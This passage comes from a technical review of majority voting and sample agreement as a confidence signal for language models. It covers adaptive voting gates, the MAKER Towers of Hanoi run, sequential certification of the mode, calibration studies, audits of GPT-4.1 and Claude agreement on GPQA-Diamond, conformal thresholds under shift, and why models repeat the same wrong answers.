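Because voting can help on some questions and hurt on others, Bahuguna tried two gates for choosing when to vote, neither of which needs an answer key. The agreement gate described earlier, which votes over 64 samples only if too few of the first eight agree, was right on 36.8% of questions for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama. Always voting over 64 samples gave almost the same accuracy, but the gate saved computation by using an average of 40 samples for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

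Bahuguna regards the failure of agreement as an open problem, but the gate's design seems to explain at least the flat accuracy. When six or more of eight samples agree, their answer is nearly always the mode, so a vote over 64 would have returned it too. Both branches of the gate therefore estimate the mode. To avoid the losses, a gate would have to detect questions on which the mode is wrong and return a single sample instead. Even then, that sample would have only a modest chance of being right.

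The entropy gate accepted the majority of four samples if the average entropy of the model's token probabilities was low, and otherwise took the majority of 64. On the 151 held-out questions, its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the full vote for both models. But Bahuguna found that the gate mostly measured how predictable the prose was, because reasoning chains averaged 602 tokens and only one of those was the answer.

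Bahuguna also measured certainty at the answer token itself, using new samples from Qwen. Even samples that disagreed with the majority usually gave their answer with near-total certainty. In the median case, the model assigned the chosen letter more than 700 million times the probability of the next most likely one. Across the benchmark, extreme certainty was somewhat more common in correct samples (82%) than in wrong ones (76%). Within a single question there was no detectable difference, so certainty can't help to choose between conflicting samples.

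These measurements led Bahuguna to correct the paper. In the first version, Bahuguna concluded from the two gates that confidence doesn't track correctness. In the second, Bahuguna withdrew that as a general claim because one gate had not measured confidence in the answer. In the third, Bahuguna withdrew support for three results about a method, based on work by Chen and colleagues, for estimating the best number of votes from a few samples. When Bahuguna repeated the analysis with 20 random seeds, the three results held under 8, 14 and 14 of them, short of the 16 required. The main finding about individual questions did not change.

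#### Larger and newer models

It is unclear how far these losses carry over to models that reason at length. Bahuguna tried to include three such models but could not afford to run them on a service that charges by the token. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, never reached an answer before running out of tokens, whether the limit was 2,048 or 4,096.

The closest evidence on frontier models comes from a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the Zhang and colleagues discussed earlier), which Bahuguna cites. They tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded, on financial questions, and the models answered about nine in ten correctly. They reworded each question without changing its meaning, rather than resampling answers to the same wording. In 60% of the errors, at least 80% of the answers agreed across the rewordings. If resampling gives similar results, which seems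 likely because it changes less, voting would leave most of these models' remaining errors in place. It would also do little harm, because a model that is consistently wrong on a question has almost no accuracy to lose on it.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when every question is easy and the occasional error is random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built around this case. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would be expected to fail after about a thousand moves.

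MAKER handles each move as a separate question. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and a single rival has the rest, the correct one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

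With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the whole task has a 99.9% chance of success. With an error rate of 1 in 100, a lead of three would give a 34% chance, and a lead of four would raise it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

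The calculation assumes that the correct answer is the mode on every one of the million moves. If the model preferred a wrong move in even one position, voting would select it and the run would fail. Several features of the experiment made this unlikely:

- The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- Each call covered a single move and left out the history, which could otherwise have confused the model as it grew.
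- Errors rarely recurred at the same step. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong in both.
- MAKER discarded responses that were overlong or badly formatted, and drew new ones. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

The trial runs are reasonably strong evidence on the third point. At an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, each run would contain roughly ten errors. If the correlation were similar to the 0.57 in the earlier example, we would expect five or six of those steps to go wrong again in the other run.

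Even so, some steps were more error-prone than others. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long responses and repaired faulty formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than a uniform error rate would predict. Discarding suspect responses had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced these double errors, which mattered more. One step still took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail, and suggest rewording the prompt if resampling isn't enough.

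Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and they chose the puzzle to test execution rather than insight. Their results with MAKER show that voting can remove rare, scattered errors almost completely. GPQA-Diamond is much less favorable to voting, because a small model's most probable answer to many of its questions is wrong.

### Certifying the mode

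A fixed number of votes wastes samples on clear questions and may be too few for close ones. An alternative is to stop once one answer is far enough ahead. However, checking the count after every sample makes an ordinary significance test understate the risk of error, because each check is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real lead.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan avoid this with a stopping rule that works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with a stake of 1. Each vote for the current leader multiplies the stake by 1.5, each vote for the runner-up halves it, and other votes leave it unchanged. If the two answers are equally probable, the bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The gambler can therefore check after every vote and stop once the stake reaches 20. Eight votes in a row for the leader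 are enough. The full rule adjusts the odds as votes come in. It also runs a second bet, on the leader against all the answers other than the runner-up combined, and stops when both bets have succeeded.

If the two leading answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the permitted error rate is ε, the rule needs roughly

2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² · ln(1/ε)

samples. For the cyclist at a 5% error rate, that is about 120, after which the rule would certify 20 km/h, the wrong answer.

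On the multiplication, the same rule would almost never certify an answer, even though the vote would be practically certain to pick the correct total. The correct total has a probability of 30%, and the thirteen totals left after setting aside a runner-up have a combined probability of 65%, so the second bet loses. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan describe a more general version that tests more of the leading rivals one by one. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with long lists of rare answers. Its rule compares a chosen answer with its strongest rival, and separately sets an upper limit on the probability of any single answer that hasn't yet appeared. After 100 samples, for example, an unseen answer is very unlikely to have a probability above 7%. The user has to choose the answer to be certified before looking at the votes that will test it.

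In practice, these rules save samples without improving the answers. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested theirs on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a limit of 100 samples and an error rate of 10%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 62.2% both with the rule, which used 75 samples on average, and with all 100. The smaller 1.5B model scored 36.8% with the rule, using 87 samples, and 36.6% with all 100. These scores include questions on which the rule reached the limit without certifying an answer. A plain vote over ten samples already scored 61.6% and 36.0%, so most of the sampling went into establishing the mode and had little effect on accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) adds that stopping after two samples instead of five reduces sampling by a factor of 2.5 at most, whereas recognizing that a question needs no vote avoids all the extra sampling.

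The certificate doesn't establish whether the mode is correct, because no step of the procedure uses the correct answer. Lowering the permitted error rate only makes the rule more likely to identify the model's most common answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan justify returning the mode as the best choice relative to the model's own uncertainty: anyone who took the model's probabilities as their own beliefs would pick it. This doesn't establish that those probabilities are accurate. They write at one point that enough samples guarantee a "correct" vote, but the bound guarantees only agreement with the mode. Ota and colleagues state that their guarantee is distinct from correctness. One of their examples is emergency triage, in which a model's answers would determine how soon a doctor sees each patient. A 1% error rate would limit the chance of misidentifying the model's most common answer, but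 the chance of misjudging the patient could be far higher.

The guarantee also depends on how the samples were drawn. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) considers samples that continue from the same opening reasoning, which developers may reuse to save computation. The samples can be independent given that opening, and a certificate for the most probable continuation is valid. But if the opening already averages the cyclist's two speeds, nearly every continuation will give 20 km/h, even if the model would usually have started differently and answered 15.

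## How well does agreement predict a correct answer?

The agreement share is calibrated as a confidence score if about 90% of answers with a share of 0.9 are right, and likewise at other levels. Separately, AUROC measures whether right answers tend to have higher shares than wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher share than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

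A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at an agreement share of 0.9 | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | no such answers |
| Right at a share of 0.75 | no such answers | no such answers | 75 of 100 |
| Right at a share of 0.6 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | no such answers |
| Average gap between share and accuracy | 0 | 35 points | 0 |
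| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Models A and B rank their answers about equally well, but model B's most consistent answers are wrong 40% of the time. Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify which 25 answers are wrong. The average gap in the table is called the expected calibration error. Researchers calculate it by grouping answers by confidence, then averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size.

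### Calibration in base models

The best evidence for reading the share of samples that agree as the probability that their answer is correct comes from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and compared the share of samples in the largest group with how often that group was right. They used two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of factual questions, none of them multiple choice.

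Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration didn't depend on accuracy, since a weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary enough on the questions it gets wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the way base models are trained. During training, a model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on a group of two-option questions a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70%, but is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is

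−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered the 70% to 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that training finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

Because a model writes one token at a time, making answers that mean "Paris" less likely requires changing the probabilities from the first token on. This adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how often its own answer will mean "Paris", whether or not Paris is correct. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict the models' answer distributions on GSM8K. Where the add-on predicted well, the original model was usually well calibrated.

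A reasoning chain breaks this condition on hard problems, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the steps. Base models that reasoned were poorly calibrated on the mathematics sets, but they were underconfident, which is safer than being overconfident. On GSM8K, their majority answers were almost always right, even when the majority was weak.

Instruction tuning more often caused overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one tuned on example responses, and one further tuned on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The last was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the explanation, since tuning on example responses uses the same penalty as the original training and tuning on preferences does not.

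Further training doesn't always have this effect. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) asked several models each question 100 times. For every model, more frequent answers were more likely to be correct, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee this for the tuned reasoning models that most people now use.

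### An audit of 265,000 samples

Ding's audit tested agreement in tuned models on difficult questions. Each of the 53 people on the graduate course made one of three comparisons: GPT-4.1 nano against mini, mini with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. They took questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. This produced 5,300 runs on 394 different questions. On average, two or three people covered each combination of question and condition.

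For each of the twelve combinations of comparison, condition and test, Ding calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the agreement share and whether the majority answer was right. Zero would mean no association, and the maximum is below 1 because the outcome is only right or wrong. When half the answers are right, even a perfect ranking gives about 0.87. The correlations were all positive, from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA-Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

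The results on GPQA-Diamond show what this means for someone who accepts only answers with a high share:

| | Mean agreement share | Majority wrong, all questions | Questions with a share of 0.8 or more | Majority wrong on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% |
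| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other the most, and it gained the least from the threshold, which lowered its error rate by only four percentage points. More than three quarters of its answers reached 0.8, so the threshold excluded few of them. The 95% interval for the 48% figure runs from 40% to 56%. Step-by-step reasoning improved mini's accuracy by about seven points on both tests, but Ding found that it made agreement at most marginally better at predicting a correct majority.

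Many of the confident errors recurred across prompts. On 28% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran it, even though each person wrote their own prompts. A few of these questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

#### Shuffling the options

Agreement on a multiple-choice question can also come from a preference for a position, such as option C, regardless of its content. To check for this, Ding ran 48 questions with the answer options in their original order and in two random orders. If a model chose by content, its majority answer would follow the same option to its new position.

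The majority answer had the same content in all three orders of the answer options on 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and only 35% for mini. Both before and after shuffling, the two models chose D about 15% of the time, well below the 25% expected with balanced answers. High agreement can therefore partly reflect the layout of the question.

Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. These drops are harder to explain by a fixed preference for certain letters, because the correct answers were originally spread evenly over the four letters and such a preference should have lowered accuracy about as much in either order. Familiarity with the original order could explain them, but so could chance in such a small sample.

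#### How far the results can be trusted

As mentioned earlier, the prompts varied and the model versions weren't recorded. The participants may also have shared code. Althoubi points out that the way the data were gathered limits how precisely anyone can interpret the 48% figure. Ding also counted outputs without a readable answer as wrong, so some errors may be formatting failures.

Ding therefore repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini with recorded model versions, one fixed prompt, 48 GPQA-Diamond questions and 20 samples per question. Each model's majority answer was correct on 48% of questions, but GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 81% of questions, compared with 63% for mini. This confirms that the larger model was more consistent but not more accurate. The evidence that its agreement also predicted correctness less well is weaker, because the correlations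 between agreement and correctness were 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, too close to distinguish with 48 questions.

A similar check on three Claude models used ten samples per question. Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of the ten samples on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. However, their overall accuracies of 58% and 63% differ by only about two questions out of 48. Ding could not control the temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning. The scores are also low for models of this generation, so the questions or the way they were asked may have been unrepresentative. The check supports the claim that recent models can be consistently wrong, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

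### Why a useful ranking can be unsafe as a threshold

Agreement does rank answers fairly well in many settings. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks. With more samples, the AUROC of the agreement share rose in every area:

| | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
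| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Other sciences | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Humanities | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Part of the improvement is expected because two samples can only agree or disagree, while eight can agree to different degrees. In the sciences, asking a model once for its confidence ranked answers about as well as agreement among five samples did. Averaging agreement with stated confidence worked better still, reaching 0.80 with two samples.

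A user with time to check only some of the answers could sensibly start with those that have the lowest shares, as long as errors are more common there than elsewhere. But to accept every answer above a threshold, the user needs to know the error rate among the accepted answers, which AUROC doesn't determine. In the opening example, models A and B have nearly the same AUROC, but answers with a share of 0.9 are wrong 10% of the time for one model and 40% for the other.

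Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, provides a real case. Kotte compared up to six confidence scores on eight datasets, and agreement among ten samples ranked best on seven of them. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, its AUROC averaged 0.81, but the models were wrong 80% of the time. Suppose a user wants at most 10% errors among accepted answers. Even with a perfect ranking, the 20% of answers that are right could make up 90% of the accepted ones only if the system accepted no more than about 22% of the questions. In general, with an overall error rate μ and a target α below it, the system must reject at least

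(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. With the real, imperfect scores, Kotte could not certify any threshold on NQ Open, even for a target of 20%.

When a model is very accurate, agreement can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models gave the same answer in all five samples on 92% to 97% of the questions in an official law-school admission test. The few errors were also unanimous. Accepting unanimous answers would still have been fairly safe on this test, because the models were right on nearly all the questions.

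Agreement is safer to use for deciding when to stop sampling, because this requires only an estimate of which answer will win the vote. Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once the samples reached a consensus. The rule used 60% fewer samples with no change in the error rate of the majority answer.

Passing low-agreement questions to a stronger model is less certain to help, because the result depends on how that model answers them. In Ding's data, passing such questions up through the GPT-4.1 family gave at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini throughout gave 40%. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, calculates the accuracy gain from replacing answers as the share of all tasks where a wrong answer becomes right, minus the share where a right answer becomes wrong. A score could therefore identify every error and still produce no gain if all the replacements were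 wrong. In one set of tests with Qwen2.5-3B, agreement between answers to reworded prompts had an AUROC of 0.99, but the system that acted on it had exactly the same successes and failures as a single sample, with more than four times as many calls.

### Estimating the error rate at each level

A user can measure how reliable agreement is for a particular job, given a set of questions with known answers. These should be a random sample of the questions the system will face, and the model, prompt, temperature, number of samples and grouping rule should match those in actual use. The user samples each question, records the agreement share and whether the majority answer was right, and counts the errors at each level. For 300 questions with ten samples each, the invented results might be:

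| Samples that agree | Questions | Majority wrong | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 150 | 12 | 8% | 13% |
| 8 or 9 | 75 | 15 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 or fewer | 75 | 45 | 60% | 70% |

The last column gives the Clopper–Pearson limit, which allows for luck in the choice of questions. It is the error rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. The observed error rate of 8% is below the 10% that a user might tolerate, but the data don't rule out 13%. At the same observed rate, it would take roughly 650 unanimous answers to bring the limit below 10%.

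The precision of an estimated error rate at a given level of agreement depends on the number of labelled questions at that level. Drawing more samples per question gives a better estimate of the share that agree on an answer, but adds no evidence about how often answers with that share are right. If the answers to all n questions at a level are correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A user therefore needs at least 29 questions to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, and at least 299 to show that it is below 1%.

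Trying many thresholds and keeping the best-looking one makes the limit too optimistic, because each attempt is another chance to get a lucky result. Kotte avoids this by starting with the strictest threshold, relaxing it step by step, and stopping at the first one that fails.

### Why the rate may not carry over

The same model, at the same level of agreement, can have different error rates depending on the mix of questions. In the earlier two-option example, a quarter of the questions were hard, so 25% of the answers with about 90% agreement were wrong. If a tenth had been hard, 10% of those answers would have been wrong, and agreement would have happened to match accuracy. If half had been hard, 50% would have been wrong.

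The error rate among unanimous answers can differ greatly between sets of medical questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question, mainly from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On the expert-level MedXpertQA, where the system did little better than guessing, 79.0% were wrong. Using the MedQA rate to predict the MedXpertQA rate would have underestimated it almost sixfold.

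The same problem affects base models, whose calibration is also an average over a set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated on questions that resemble the training text, and consider TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, a likely exception.

Formal guarantees have the same limitation, because they assume that the labelled questions and the future ones come from the same source. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset for a 10% error target and applied them to another. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers and met it in the other two only by rejecting almost every answer. These were severe tests, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new questions.

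A change in the mix of familiar questions can be enough to push errors above the limit a threshold was set to meet. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) found that a moderate shift in the mix did this in up to 47% of trials on multiple-choice questions. The score was the model's probability for its chosen option rather than agreement, but a threshold on agreement depends on the mix in the same way. The paper recommends separate thresholds for groups of questions, such as subjects or levels of difficulty, which requires enough labelled examples in each group.

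Kotte also tested a monitor that updated its estimates as it received the correct answers. It kept to the target error rate in all 16 transfers, but it needed the correct answer to every question, including those on which the system had abstained. Kotte proves that if feedback is available only on accepted answers, no method that ever accepts an answer can guarantee the target error rate when the questions can change arbitrarily.

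## Why does a model repeat the same wrong answer?

A model repeats the same wrong answer in nearly every sample because it assigns that answer nearly all the probability. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the extreme case, in which all the samples are wrong and mean the same thing, a self-consistent error. They suggest that misconceptions in the training text or biases from supervised training may cause these errors, but they tested neither explanation.

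Other researchers have tested some of the possible causes more directly. A cause counts as isolated in the table if an experiment changed only that factor.

| Possible cause | Example | Has an experiment isolated it? |
|---|---|---|
| A misconception common in the training text | Repeating the myth that people use only 10% of their brains | No |
| A strong association that displaces the right fact | Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia | Yes, in small models trained on invented people |
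| A misreading or shortcut that most reasoning chains share | Averaging the cyclist's two speeds | No |
| A preference for an option's position | Choosing option C whatever it contains | Partly: shuffling the options changed many majority answers |
| Post-training that concentrates probability | A 60–40 split between two answers becoming 95–5 | Partly: training narrowed the range of answers, but few measurements single out the wrong ones |

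### Guesses about unfamiliar facts

A model that doesn't know a fact may give a different wrong answer each time it is asked. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyze arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from patterns if it hasn't seen them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

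Their theorem on arbitrary facts relates a base model's error rate to the singleton rate s, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. For a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the bound is about 18%. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has to guess those.

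The theorem limits how often the model is wrong but does not cover how its errors are distributed. That they should scatter can be inferred from another part of the proof, where Kalai and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight. They construct a calibrated model that memorizes every fact it has seen and answers unfamiliar questions by picking from all possible answers with equal probability. Two wrong birthdays from this model for the same person would match once in 364 times. Calibration pushes towards this behavior, because a model that gave 1 January for every stranger would be perfectly consistent but right only about once in 365 times, and so poorly calibrated.

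Real models can depart from this, especially after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and that Llama-2-13B-chat answers "5" about as often. These results show that a model may have a strong default even when it has no reason to prefer an answer, although picking a random number isn't a factual question.

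### Misconceptions and strong associations

Repetition is easier to explain when the training text favors one wrong answer. If most pages on a subject repeat a myth, a model that reproduces the frequencies of the text will repeat it too. Kalai and colleagues list this among the causes of error under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but they don't analyze it formally. They cite studies in which models reproduced mistakes from their training data, and add that post-training reduces some common misconceptions. This evidence makes the cause credible but doesn't show how many repeated errors it accounts for.

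One result suggests that myths on the web aren't the main cause. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too on only 9.6% of them. If myths on the web caused most such errors, we would expect models from different companies to share more of them. The comparison is a weak test, though, because the Llama model is five times larger and may have been able to answer more of the questions correctly.

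A model can also get a fact wrong when no page states it wrongly, because words in the question are strongly associated with another answer. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a prompt in which the words "Lion King" strengthen the association with Elton John. The model may still have stored the right fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" when the same model can answer the question correctly, for instance if it is worded differently.

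Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, isolated this cause by inventing 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined each attribute. Otherwise, the researchers drew it at random from all possible values. They trained small models, with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, on data that differed only in ρ.

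As ρ rose, detectors that used the models' token probabilities or internal activations became much worse at recognizing hallucinations. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less often when ρ was higher. Larger models were no more resistant.

At ρ = 0.9, a calibrated model that had learned only the surname pattern would answer with the surname's usual city in about 90% of samples about a stranger. That answer would be right for about 90% of strangers and wrong for the rest, and the samples would agree equally often in both cases.

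Wang, Dong and colleagues also looked for the effect in larger models, including GPT-5, on a set of short factual questions. They measured how often the names in a question and in the model's majority answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Agreement among ten samples rose with this overlap. That alone is weak evidence, because true facts produce overlap too. Paris and France, for example, share many articles because Paris is the capital. But on two open-weight models the detectors also got worse as overlap rose, and in the highest group most of them did barely better than guessing.

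### Misreadings and shortcuts

Some errors come from how a model processes a question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word contains one D. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counts reliably because it spells out the word first. Kalai and colleagues infer that V3 is a poor model for this task, assuming that the two models had similar training data.

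They also prove that a model which can't represent the difference between right and wrong answers must make errors. In their example, two sentences begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". An old-fashioned trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it has only "out of" to go on in both cases. If it gives "her mind" probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first sentence and q in the second, so its average error rate is 50% whatever q is.

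No amount of training can remove this systematic error, but the model won't necessarily repeat the same wrong answer. When q is 0.5, its samples disagree on both sentences, whereas when q is 1, it gets the second sentence wrong in the same way every time. The theorem gives the same error rate for both values of q, so it can't by itself explain why a model keeps giving one wrong answer.

A tempting first step, such as averaging the cyclist's two speeds, plausibly appears in most reasoning chains because they all start from the same question and weights. Testing whether this step causes the repeated wrong answer would require changing only that step, for example by supplying the correct one, and comparing the final answers. Ding's shuffling experiment suggests that in a multiple-choice test, a model can also take a shortcut by choosing an option based on its position.

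### Reasoning switched on and off

Althoubi found that written reasoning made repeated errors more common in Qwen3, even though different reasoning chains can take different routes. Qwen3 is a family of open-weight models that can answer with or without a reasoning chain. A flag in the prompt template selects the mode and the weights stay the same, so differences in size or training data can't explain the result. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem in each mode, at temperature 0.6, from the 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions.

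To measure how concentrated the errors were, Althoubi used a collision index:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples on a problem, and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. The index is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose two of eight samples on the cyclist problem give the correct 15, four give 20, one gives 12 and one gives 25. Then n is 6, and the index is (4 × 3 + 0 + 0) / (6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six wrong samples gave 20, and 0 if no two of them matched.

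Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong samples. It rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
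| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

If reasoning had no effect, ten rises out of ten would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, but they aren't entirely, because they involve only two sets of weights. Althoubi therefore relies more on the fact that both models showed the rise on every benchmark. Individually, only six of the ten differences are clearly above zero.

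#### The control on matched problems

On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 117 problems without reasoning but on only 25 with it, so the two modes' errors come from different sets of problems. Those 25 were presumably harder, and the model might repeat the same wrong answer more often on hard problems in either mode.

Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had at least two wrong samples. One of the ten comparisons dropped out because only seven problems qualified. In the other nine, the index was still higher with reasoning, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 before matching. Althoubi also found that reasoning cut the number of distinct answers on the mathematics sets by a third to a half or more, but this is weaker evidence because a more accurate model gives fewer distinct answers anyway.

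The experiment shows that the reasoning mode is a cause of concentration, but not how it works. Training may have shaped the two modes differently, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing out a chain of reasoning from the effect of being trained to write one. Althoubi argues that a preference for certain option positions can't explain the concentration, since the weights and options are the same in both modes. But reasoning could strengthen such a preference, and only shuffling the options would rule that out. The mathematics benchmarks avoid this problem because they have no options.

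More reasoning doesn't always make a model's answers more concentrated. Althoubi cites a 2025 study in which Ghosal and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue past their normal stopping point. The models' answers became more varied and less accurate.

#### Why voting still worked

On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about the same share of errors with reasoning as without, although voting should help less if wrong answers coincide more often. It reduced the 8B model's errors by 31% with reasoning and 32% without, and the 32B model's by 29% and 30%. The 8B model's accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points with reasoning, compared with 5.0 without, but a single sample was already right 94.8% of the time with reasoning and 84.4% without, so there were far fewer errors to remove.

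Althoubi attributes this to two effects that roughly cancel out. Reasoning concentrates errors on fewer wrong answers, which matters mainly on problems where fewer than half of the samples are right. But reasoning also reduced the share of such problems in all ten comparisons, from 37% to 14% on average.

Voting seems to work less well within that smaller group. Among the group's problems with at least one correct sample, voting gave the correct answer on 7% with reasoning and 13% without for the 8B model, and on 15% with reasoning and 20% without for the 32B model. These figures come from few problems, and Althoubi regards them as consistent with the explanation rather than as confirmation.

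Reasoning improved the answers overall, but it also made the agreement share somewhat worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For the 8B model, the share's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other benchmarks combined. The 32B model showed the same pattern, although the direction varied between individual benchmarks.

### How post-training narrows the answers

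Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems with known answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

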